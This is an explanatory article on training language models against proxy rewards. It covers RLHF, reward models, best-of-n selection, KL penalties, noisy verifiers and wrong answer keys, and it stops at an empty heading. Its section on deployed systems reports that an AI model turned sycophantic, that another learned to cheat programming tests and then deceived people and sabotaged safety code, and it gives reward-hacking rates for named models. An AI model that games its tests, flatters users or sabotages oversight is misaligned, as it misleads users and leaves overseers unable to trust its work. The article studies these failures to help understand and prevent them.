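# Learning from cheap proxy measurements when the true objective is costly to measure

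## What a proxy is and why models are trained on one

In machine learning, a proxy is a cheap measurement that stands in for the quantity a developer cares about. Developers train on proxies because the real quantity often costs too much to measure at every step of training. A proxy loses information, but models trained on one often still do well at what people wanted from them. Much of the research on proxies is about why training on them works as often as it does, and what makes it fail.

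Judging a model's summary of hospital records means reading the long notes behind it. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians using a nine-item scoring form took ten minutes per summary on average. Training by trial and error needs a score for every summary the model produces during training. If a training run produced a million summaries, clinicians would need about 167,000 hours to score them, which is more than eighty years of full-time work for one person. A language model given the same notes and form scored each summary in 22 seconds, for about 5 cents. At that price a million scores would cost $50,000, and many copies of the scoring model can run at once.

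### What one judgement costs

The price of a judgement depends mostly on who makes it and how much they have to read. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, experienced professionals reviewed deliverables that models had made. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers scored and compared model-written answers to 30 tasks. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, usually get much smaller questions. They labelled TikTok comments for hate speech in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), decided whether "they" meant one person or several in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), and marked the opinions in a text and what each was about in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives typical prices, as of 2026, for a choice between two model outputs, the kind of label that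 matters most below.

| Judge | What the judge looks at | Cost of one judgement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional | A work deliverable | $86 (109 minutes) | *GDPval* |
| Lawyer | One answer, or a pair of answers | about $16 | *JudgmentBench* |
| Human annotator | A pair of model outputs | $1 to over $10 | Lambert |
| Crowdworker | A use of "they" | $0.41; $0.93 if usable | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
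| Crowdworkers | A text, with three labels | £0.41 for the three | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Crowdworker | A short comment | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Language model | A clinical summary | $0.05 | Croxford and colleagues |
| Language model | A pair of model outputs | under $0.01 | Lambert |
| Language model | A short comment | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |

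Several of these numbers are less certain than they look. The $86 is based on median wages, but the reviewers were more experienced than the median, so the real price is probably higher. The lawyers' figure is an average over 3,069 judgements with an estimated total value of $48,500, based on rates of $1,000 an hour for some of the lawyers and $125 for the others. The price of a crowd label more than doubles in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* because the researchers had to pay every worker but kept the answers of only some.

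Nor is a model's label always nearly free. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* puts it at a quarter of a cent on a self-hosted model and at about $0.36 on GPT-5.2 Pro, which is in the same range as the crowd. For preference labels, though, the gap is wide and has probably grown. In 2023 *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a model's, a factor of eleven, where Lambert's prices imply a factor of a hundred or more. (The two estimates price different kinds of human work, so the trend is only rough.)

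### True reward, proxy and proxy error

The *true objective* is what the developer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the hospital case it is something like "summaries that help doctors treat patients well". The *true reward* is the number an output would score if someone could measure the true objective exactly. Write it r\*(x, y), where x is the prompt (here, the patient's notes) and y is the output (the summary). A *proxy* is a cheaper measurement r̂(x, y) that takes its place, and the *proxy error* on that output is the difference:

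e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y)

Some papers use other terms. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "ground truth reward" for the true reward and "reward error" for any case in which the proxy differs from it.

A proxy's error is specific to each prompt and output. It can be accurate on ordinary summaries and badly wrong on strange ones, so a proxy's average quality depends on which outputs are included.

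Nobody can compute e under this definition without knowing r\*, and anyone who knew r\* would not need a proxy. Experimenters therefore choose a fixed scorer, often a large and capable one, and treat its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They train a proxy to imitate that scorer, optimise against the proxy, and track the gold reward during optimisation. This lets them measure the proxy's error relative to the gold scorer, but not any gap between the gold scorer and what people want.

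Human judgement is also a proxy. The clinician's ten-minute score stands in for whether the summary helps the patient. Similarly, Lambert points out that training chatbots on human preferences assumes that what paid labellers choose in a controlled setting matches what users will later want. So there is usually a chain from the user's benefit to the developer's idea of a good answer, then to the labeller's choice, and then to the score of a model fitted to such choices. Each link can add error. When people call a human label "the truth", they mean that it is the best measurement they can practically get.

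A proxy is also different from a noisy measurement of the right quantity. If a thermometer's needle trembles, the average of a hundred readings will still be close to the correct temperature. Climate scientists estimate past summer temperatures from the width of tree rings, but that width also depends on rainfall, soil and pests. Measuring the same ring a hundred times gives a more accurate width but no more information about how warm the summer was.

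Scores for clinical summaries can contain both noise and bias. Ten clinicians who score the same summary will differ a little, and averaging their scores reduces this noise. ROUGE, an older automatic metric, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. Croxford and colleagues fault metrics of this type for missing factual accuracy and clinical relevance, and repeating the measurement doesn't help because ROUGE gives the same score every time. The difference matters for training because random errors give a model nothing to learn from, while it can learn to produce more overlap with the reference. Most real signals contain both noise and bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made preference data has low noise and high bias.

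People used proxies long before language models existed. Engineers who cannot simulate the airflow around every candidate wing run a few simulations and fit a quick approximation, called a surrogate model, to the results. They search the surrogate for promising shapes and simulate only those. Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure, because waiting for strokes and deaths would take years.

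### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to build a proxy and train a language model on it. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but people can say which of two summaries is better, and RLHF turns many such choices into a score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and its version has all the parts that later versions share.

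The researchers began with a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible output. The *base policy* is the policy before it is optimised against the proxy.

The first step is to collect comparisons. For each post, the researchers took summaries from sources including the current policy, the base policy and the original human summary, and labellers picked the better of each pair. The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

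The second step is to fit a *reward model*, which is the proxy. The researchers took the imitation-trained model and added a layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a post and a summary. They then adjusted the whole model to make this loss small on average, where y₊ is the summary the labeller chose and y₋ the one the labeller rejected:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

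The function σ converts the difference between two summaries' scores into the probability that the labeller chose the first summary. This assumption comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every score would not change the fit. After fitting the model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

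Researchers usually test the finished reward model by measuring its *ranking accuracy*, the share of output pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward does. In practice the order comes from fresh human labels, so researchers can compute the metric without knowing the true reward. Shang and colleagues give this as a main reason for its popularity.

The third step is to optimise the policy. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score that the algorithm works with has a second term:

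R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the summary under the current policy and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the base policy. A summary is penalised if the current policy is much more likely to produce it than the base policy was, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. If the penalty is too weak, training may reach overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

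Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm in the penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies, which the next part explains. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, accordingly write the objective for each prompt as

(average proxy reward) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with λ in the role of β. The true reward appears nowhere in this expression. It will rise only so far as it goes up together with the proxy on the outputs towards which training moves the policy.

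Training on a reward model is attractive because people do the expensive part, comparing outputs, only once. At the prices Lambert gives for 2026, 64,832 comparisons would cost from $65,000 to $650,000 or more. After that, each new score requires only one run of the reward model, however many summaries the policy writes. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this as their labels accumulated.

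### Policy gradient, best-of-n and KL divergence

Nearly all the training algorithms in the third step, including PPO, RLOO and GRPO, are forms of *policy gradient*, and the differences between them matter little for the basic idea. The policy samples some outputs for a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the average. The difference between a score and the average is the *advantage*. If four summaries score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are -0.3, -0.1, 0 and 0.4. The update changes each summary's probability in proportion to its advantage, so the last summary becomes more likely, the first two become less likely, and the third stays about the same.

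How common an output already is matters too. In a simplified setting where outputs share no features, Shang and colleagues write the rate at which training raises an output's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) as

π(y) · A(y)

where A(y) is the advantage. An excellent summary that the policy almost never writes therefore gets almost no push at first. The effect of a proxy error thus depends on the policy as well as on the proxy, since an absurdly high score does little while it sits on an output with almost no chance of appearing.

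*Best-of-n* is simpler. The policy writes n outputs, the proxy scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, which avoids the risks of training, but each answer takes n times as much compute to generate. Lambert notes that related techniques often power the "Pro" tiers of chat products. Best-of-n is also convenient for research, because anyone with a policy and a proxy can run it and can optimise harder by raising n.

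Comparing the two methods requires a common measure of how far each has moved from the base policy, usually KL divergence. Each output has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the outputs the optimised policy produces, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the optimised policy keeps only a tenth of what the base policy would have written, in the same proportions, each remaining output becomes ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

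For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base policy can be derived in a few lines. Each output has a percentile u under the proxy, so u = 0.9 means the output scores above 90% of what the base policy writes. For draws from the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n draws, the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the ratio of the two densities. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This assumes that no two outputs tie; with ties, the formula gives an upper limit.

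At n = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, about as far as keeping a sixth of the base policy's outputs and dropping the rest. At n = 4 it gives 0.64 nats, and at n = 1,000 only 5.91, so moving the policy much further this way soon takes a very large number of samples. The formula doesn't depend on the proxy, so at a given n, selecting with a good proxy moves the policy as far as selecting with a worthless one, but toward different outputs.

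### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the output without a reward model. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or run code against unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour). Scores from such checks are called *verifiable rewards*. Lambert and his co-workers named the training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their autumn 2024 project on the open model Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous soon afterwards with its R1 model. The training loop is the same as the one above, except that the check replaces the reward model.

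Shang and colleagues count verifiable rewards among the imperfect proxies, even though these rewards remove the fitted model and the labellers' disagreements. Unit tests cover a finite number of cases. If three tests check a sorting function, a program that returns the right list for those three inputs and nonsense for every other input gets full marks. Even a correct program can be insecure or impossible for a colleague to maintain. Answer matching checks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks when two mistakes in its reasoning cancel out. It can also reject a correct solution, for example when a program that expects "1/2" fails to parse "0.5".

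Many tasks fall between the two: they have no answer to match, but some of their requirements can be listed. Developers have begun to train on rubrics for these tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, which a language model checks one by one. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit about ancient mysteries. Some items in its rubric are nearly mechanical, such as whether the answer names exactly five artefacts. Others are more subjective, such as whether it conveys intrigue or avoids needless detail, and for those the reward is again one model's assessment of another model's writing.

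## Random and systematic error in the training signal

Noise in a proxy usually just slows the policy's learning, but a bias towards one style of wrong answer can train the policy to give wrong answers in that style.

### Four kinds of proxy error

For training purposes, an error is noise, or *random* error, if nothing about the output except its true quality helps predict the error. Even a program that always gives the same output the same score can make random errors, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to anything the policy could learn to produce.

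A *systematic* error, or bias, is correlated with a recognisable feature of the output. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about working step by step. Length, deference and tidy formatting often have a similar effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls these "survivor features" because they are what remains when developers reduce many human wishes to one number.

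*Coarseness* is a loss of detail, and it can occur even when every verdict is right. A pass/fail mark or a single comparison between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. If 90% of answers pass, a mark carries about 0.47 bits on average. A valid proof and a lucky guess get the same mark, so training on these marks does not favor the proof.

Coarse marks also leave some samples with no training signal. All the training experiments below use GRPO. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the algorithm samples eight answers to it, all eight will pass 43% of the time, which makes every advantage zero. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 tries.

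Finally, some errors appear only on outputs unlike those in the proxy's own training data, which is one reason for the KL penalty. On such outputs, according to Wang and colleagues, the score depends mostly on surface features. Testing the proxy on the base policy's outputs won't reveal this. (Rare errors that are also very large raise a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

Fitting a reward model can turn random errors in the labels into systematic error. The random errors partly cancel when developers fit the model to thousands of labels. Whatever doesn't cancel becomes part of a fixed scoring function, and the policy can learn to exploit it like any other systematic error. Fitting can work even with very crude labels. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no human judgements. They cut passages of mathematical web text in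 two and trained reward models to prefer each passage's real second half to the second halves of other passages. This raised the models' average score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by up to 7.7 points.

### Why training can tolerate random error

Take a checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let a be the rate at which it wrongly rejects right answers, and b the rate at which it wrongly accepts wrong ones. A right answer then earns 1 − a on average, and a wrong answer earns b. If correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

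expected reward = b + (1 − a − b) × correctness

Cai and colleagues prove this and build their method on it. The leading b is the same for every answer, so it cancels when policy gradient subtracts the average, leaving the true signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. While a + b is below 1, the multiplier is positive, and right answers still gain probability on average at the expense of wrong ones. When a + b is exactly 1, the checker provides no training signal on average, and above 1, training favors wrong answers on average.

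Suppose the checker rejects 20% of right answers (a = 0.2) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1). Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1, a gap of 0.7 instead of the 1 a perfect checker would give. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.38, so the average advantage is 0.42 for right answers and −0.28 for wrong ones. These have the same signs as the 0.6 and −0.4 a perfect checker would give, but are 0.7 times as large.

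Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rate or Fate?*, using a mathematical model of GRPO, that random error does little more than change the rate of learning. In their model, it doesn't change the final outcome as long as a + b stays below 1. They estimate that a checker with a multiplier of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

With a KL penalty, noise in the checker lowers the accuracy of the optimal policy, and longer training can't make up for it. The optimal policy multiplies the base policy's odds of a right answer by e^((1 − a − b)/λ), where a and b are the checker's error rates and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ = 0.5 and the base policy is right 40% of the time, the optimal policy is right 83% of the time with a perfect checker and 73% with the noisy one. The noise has the same effect as making the penalty 1.4 times as strong, so a developer who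 knows the error rates can compensate by lowering λ.

The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every problem and every style of answer. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and note that real checkers violate it.

### When the errors favour one kind of wrong answer

In this example, the same checker now favours one recognisable kind of wrong answer, passing it 90% of the time. It still passes right answers 80% of the time and ordinary wrong answers 10%. The base policy gives 40% right answers, 55% ordinary wrong answers and 5% of the favoured kind. The table shows how the policy that maximises expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty changes as the penalty gets weaker.

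| Penalty weight λ | Right | Ordinary wrong | Favoured wrong | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 23% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 52% | under 0.1% | 48% | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 5% | under 0.1% | 95% | 0.89 |

Accuracy doubles and then collapses, while the proxy reward rises throughout. At first, right answers score above the average reward because most other answers score lower. This lasts until the favoured kind of wrong answer is seven times as common as ordinary wrong answers. After that, right answers score below average and training makes them less common. If the favoured kind had passed only 10% of the time, like the other wrong answers, accuracy at λ = 0.1 would have been 99.9%.

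This is hard to detect from overall error rates. The checker accepts 17% of the base policy's wrong answers, so a + b is about 0.37, which looks safe. But b is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently gives, so as the favoured kind displaces the others, b climbs towards 0.9 and a + b towards 1.1. A developer who measures a and b only once, before training, will miss the change.

Real judges can start out much worse. Cai and colleagues ran two checkers on 500 answers that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to competition-style maths problems. A rule-based program wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Cai and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on this benchmark is about 52%. If that rate holds for these 500 answers, a is about 0.2 and b is 0 for the program. For the judge, a is about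 0.3 and b is about 0.7, so a + b is close to 1.

The training results fit this fairly well. Rewards from the rule-based program raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 25.2% to 41.1%, while rewards from a language-model judge raised it only to 29.6%. With Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the program's rewards raised accuracy from 12.6% to 15.9%, but the judge's rewards lowered it to 8.7%.

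### Experiments with noisy verifiers

Rad and colleagues tested the a + b rule directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs on 10,239 problems with unit tests, and randomly flipped the test results at rates they chose. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| False rejections (a) | False acceptances (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
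|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results follow the order the formula predicts, with a sharp break at zero. With a multiplier of 0.7, the model improved by 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 points with perfect marks. Rad and colleagues stopped every run after two passes through the data, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

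The two runs with a multiplier of 0.3 differ because false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false rejections, which is the opposite of what happened. The early stage of training explains the difference better. When the model gets seven answers in eight wrong, a false acceptance rate of 0.7 makes about 61% of all marks wrong. A false rejection rate of 0.7 makes only 9% wrong, because there are so few right answers to reject. GRPO also divides advantages by the spread of the rewards, and the false acceptances widen that spread, which shrinks the useful signal further.

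Other results suggest that random error can do more than slow training. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on maths with noisy rewards, apparently at their default noise rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the same as in the example above. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, and its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Training with clean rewards left both scores roughly unchanged. The formula describes only the average update, so it doesn't capture every way a real training run can go wrong.

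Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Right answers in every format were still accepted more often than wrong ones, and a + b never exceeded 0.65. The simple theory predicts an improvement under these conditions, but training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. One possible reason is that identical outputs always received the same verdict, so errors on repeated outputs could not average out. Two corrected versions of the training method reached 31.2% and 31.9%, but they also dropped GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards within each group, so the noise may not account for the whole difference.

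### Wrong answer keys

In practice, many errors in verifiable rewards come from the answer key. A wrong key stays wrong throughout training, unlike a random flip. The checker rejects every right answer to that problem and accepts one particular wrong answer, so training on it pushes the model in the wrong direction.

A policy can still improve when some answer keys are wrong, as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose a share w of keys is wrong, and a wrong answer matches a wrong key with probability m. Over all problems, right answers pass at a rate of 1 − w and wrong answers at a rate of w × m. With 70% of keys wrong, right answers still pass more often if m is below about 0.43. This is likely if the policy's mistakes are scattered and the wrong keys are arbitrary, but much less likely if the keys contain the same mistakes that the policy tends to make.

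The averaging also works only if the policy learns something that carries over from one problem to another. A policy that memorises the labelled answer to each problem learns the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Rahman and colleagues found that tolerance for wrong labels varied widely. Most of their combinations of model and subject held up with 30% of labels wrong, and Alibaba's Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science. But Qwen's performance fell when 50% were wrong on graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training text, and so did Llama's on maths. Llama's training reward rose similarly regardless of the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising them.

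Zhu and Kang (2026) are more pessimistic in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as answer keys, so training rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. When every key was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, than after training on clean data. When 10% of the keys were wrong, it scored 1.5 points lower.

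They then studied human errors by correcting the mistakes they found in 372 of 600 training examples randomly sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five base models were 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Human annotation errors are often systematic, since an ambiguous question can mislead many annotators in the same way.

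The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether a model trained with poor supervision still improves on new problems. Zhu and Kang measure how far such a model falls short of one trained on clean data. A model can improve a good deal with bad labels and still score several points lower than it would have with clean ones.

### Spurious Rewards

The results hardest to fit into this account are in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), which reports that some models improved at maths when the reward was random or went only to incorrect answers. According to Zhu and Kang's summary, training on incorrect labels raised MATH-500 scores by up to 24 points and came within 5 points of training on correct ones. A random reward has a + b = 1, so it carries no information about which answers are right, and any improvement must have another source.

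Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthened reasoning habits the model had acquired in pretraining. A feature of GRPO called clipping could do this even with random rewards. Clipping stops an update once it has changed the probability of a piece of text by more than a set proportion, often 20%. If the model already gives a word a probability of 90%, that word can't become 20% more likely, so the upper limit never stops an increase, while the lower limit still stops decreases. Random increases and decreases therefore leave a net drift towards what the model already tends to write, which raises accuracy if those habits are good.

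This would explain why the effect depends so much on the model. Rahman and colleagues note that methods which work on one model family often fail on others. In their experiments, even correct rewards seem to have worked largely by drawing out abilities the models already had. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from training on just eight problems, about the same as it gained from 2,048 problems at that stage of training. They also made Llama behave more like Qwen by pretraining it further on maths and examples of explicit reasoning. In Rad and colleagues' experiment on Python, half of the correct solutions were marked wrong and half of the incorrect ones were marked right, which amounts to a random reward, and Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points.

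Zhu and Kang dispute the evidence itself. They checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, they checked the labels more fully and removed 16.4% of them. A model trained on the rest did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. Much of the reported gain may therefore have come from learning the answer format. The trained model also beat the base policy only when given a single attempt at each problem, and it solved fewer problems than the base policy when given several.

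This is a strong objection to the claim about incorrect labels, but it doesn't address the claim about random rewards. Zhu and Kang did train a model on random answer keys, such as a number from 1 to 1,000, and it performed well below the base policy. But a random key rejects nearly every answer and occasionally rewards one arbitrary number, which is very different from rewarding each answer by coin toss. Rahman and colleagues mention another doubt, that some papers may have understated how well the models performed before training.

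The practical lesson is that a higher benchmark score after training doesn't show that the reward was informative. Developers can find out by training the same model with a reward for format alone, or with a random one, and comparing the gains.

### Cases from deployed systems

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the failure, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

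User ratings contain a lot of random error, but that doesn't explain why the model moved in this particular direction. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the error is systematic, and more ratings won't remove it. The signal is also coarse, since an answer can get a thumbs-up for being useful or for being pleasant to read.

The ratings may not have caused the problem on their own. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI thought that several changes that looked good separately may have combined to produce the result. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train an otherwise identical version without them, and its account includes no such comparison.

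*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) provides better evidence about cause because its researchers set up the conditions themselves. They gave a model information about ways to pass programming tests without doing the task, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat in this way, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by deceiving people and sabotaging code for safety research. Wang and colleagues treat this spread from narrow shortcuts to wider misconduct as one of the main recent findings about reward hacking.

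The tests made a systematic error of the kind in the table above by passing one recognisable type of wrong answer. Telling the model about the exploits corresponds to raising that type's share in the base policy, so that training had something to reinforce. The proxy error was not the only cause of the wider misconduct. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Because the researchers chose exploitable environments and told the model about the exploits, the study doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in ordinary training.

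Outside testers can measure how often finished models cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan compares leading models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often a model gets round the rules to score higher without completing the task (reward hacking). In late 2026, the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reported rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

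Fakti.bg reports 25 scenarios for the lowest rate. With one pass/fail run of each scenario, the smallest rate above zero would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or finer scoring. Small differences between models could easily depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. A gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% probably reflects a real difference in behaviour on these tasks, but it is weak evidence of what caused that difference. The models differ in their pretraining, reward signals, safety training and ability to find exploits. A model with a low rate may have trained on rewards that were just as faulty and then had the behaviour trained out. To trace a rate back to the reward signal, a developer would need to train the same base policy twice, changing only the reward, and test both versions.

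## When a correct ranking is enough

A proxy can score every output wrongly and still lead to the right choice. Suppose three summaries of the same patient's notes have true rewards of 2, 5 and 6, and a proxy scores them 10, 11 and 30. The proxy's errors are 8, 6 and 24, but choosing the summary with the highest proxy score still gives the best one.

The argument that relative accuracy is enough generalises this example. The user chooses the prompt, so a policy only has to choose among outputs to that prompt. That choice depends only on how the outputs rank, so a proxy error does no harm unless it changes their order. If this is right, a proxy only has to rank those outputs correctly, which is much less demanding than scoring them accurately.

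The argument is exactly right for best-of-n, which picks one output, but only partly right for training. Training sets the probabilities of all outputs, and the gaps between scores affect those probabilities.

### What each method ignores

Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest proxy score, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change which output it keeps. For example, a developer could square positive scores, take their logarithm or convert them to ranks. The function can differ between prompts because best-of-n only compares outputs for the same prompt.

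Policy gradient updates depend on scores only through the advantages, which are each score minus the average for its prompt. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt also adds 100 to the average, so the advantages stay the same. Doubling every score doubles the advantages, which is the same as doubling the size of the training steps if there is no KL penalty. If there is a KL penalty, doubling the scores also halves the penalty's relative weight.

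Because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, it ignores positive rescaling as well as added constants. (If there is a KL penalty, this is exactly true only when the algorithm applies it separately, after the division.)

But some increasing functions of the score do change GRPO's advantages. The four summaries from earlier scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives them advantages of −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. Squaring the scores keeps their order but changes the advantages to −0.93, −0.52, −0.22 and 1.68. Training now makes the third summary less likely, whereas before it had no push in either direction.

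Pass/fail rewards avoid this problem because, with only two possible scores, any change that keeps their order amounts to adding a constant and rescaling. A checker that gives 0.3 for a fail and 0.8 for a pass therefore trains the same policy under GRPO as one that gives 0 and 1. The relative sizes of the gaps matter only when there are three or more different scores.

### What comparisons reveal about the true reward

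RLHF fits reward models using the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that a labeller prefers output y to output y′ for the same prompt:

P(y beats y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) )

Solving for the difference in reward gives

r(y) − r(y′) = log [ P / (1 − P) ]

If 73% of labellers prefer y, for example, the reward gap is 1. So the win rates determine the gaps between outputs as well as their order. If two reward functions predict the same win rate for every pair of outputs to a prompt, they agree on every gap, so they can differ only by a constant on that prompt. When labellers only compare outputs to the same prompt, this unknown constant can be different for each prompt. Policy gradient ignores these constants, so such comparisons suit it well.

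Labellers' choices can reveal the size of the gap in value between two outputs, even though the choices contain no numbers, because labellers sometimes disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each output has a fixed value, that each labeller sees this value with some personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Labellers then disagree often when two outputs are close in value and rarely when they are far apart. If labellers always agreed, the data would contain only the order of the outputs, and the fitted gaps would grow without limit.

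The gaps also depend on the assumed distribution of the biases. Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution, while Thurstone's older, related model assumes a Gaussian one. Both models give the same order, but a 99% preference implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% preference does under Bradley-Terry, and 3.8 times as large under Thurstone's model. Large gaps are also hard to measure because the win rate barely changes as they grow. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 5 implies a win rate of 99.3%, and a gap of 6 implies 99.8%. The order that a reward model learns is therefore more trustworthy than its gaps.

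Reward models have much less data per item than the competitions for which statisticians developed these formulas. Sun and colleagues compare them with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical RLHF dataset, each output appears in one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate its value from comparisons of similar outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way converges to the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features the network receives, and that few comparisons are between outputs of very different quality.

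### Order consistency

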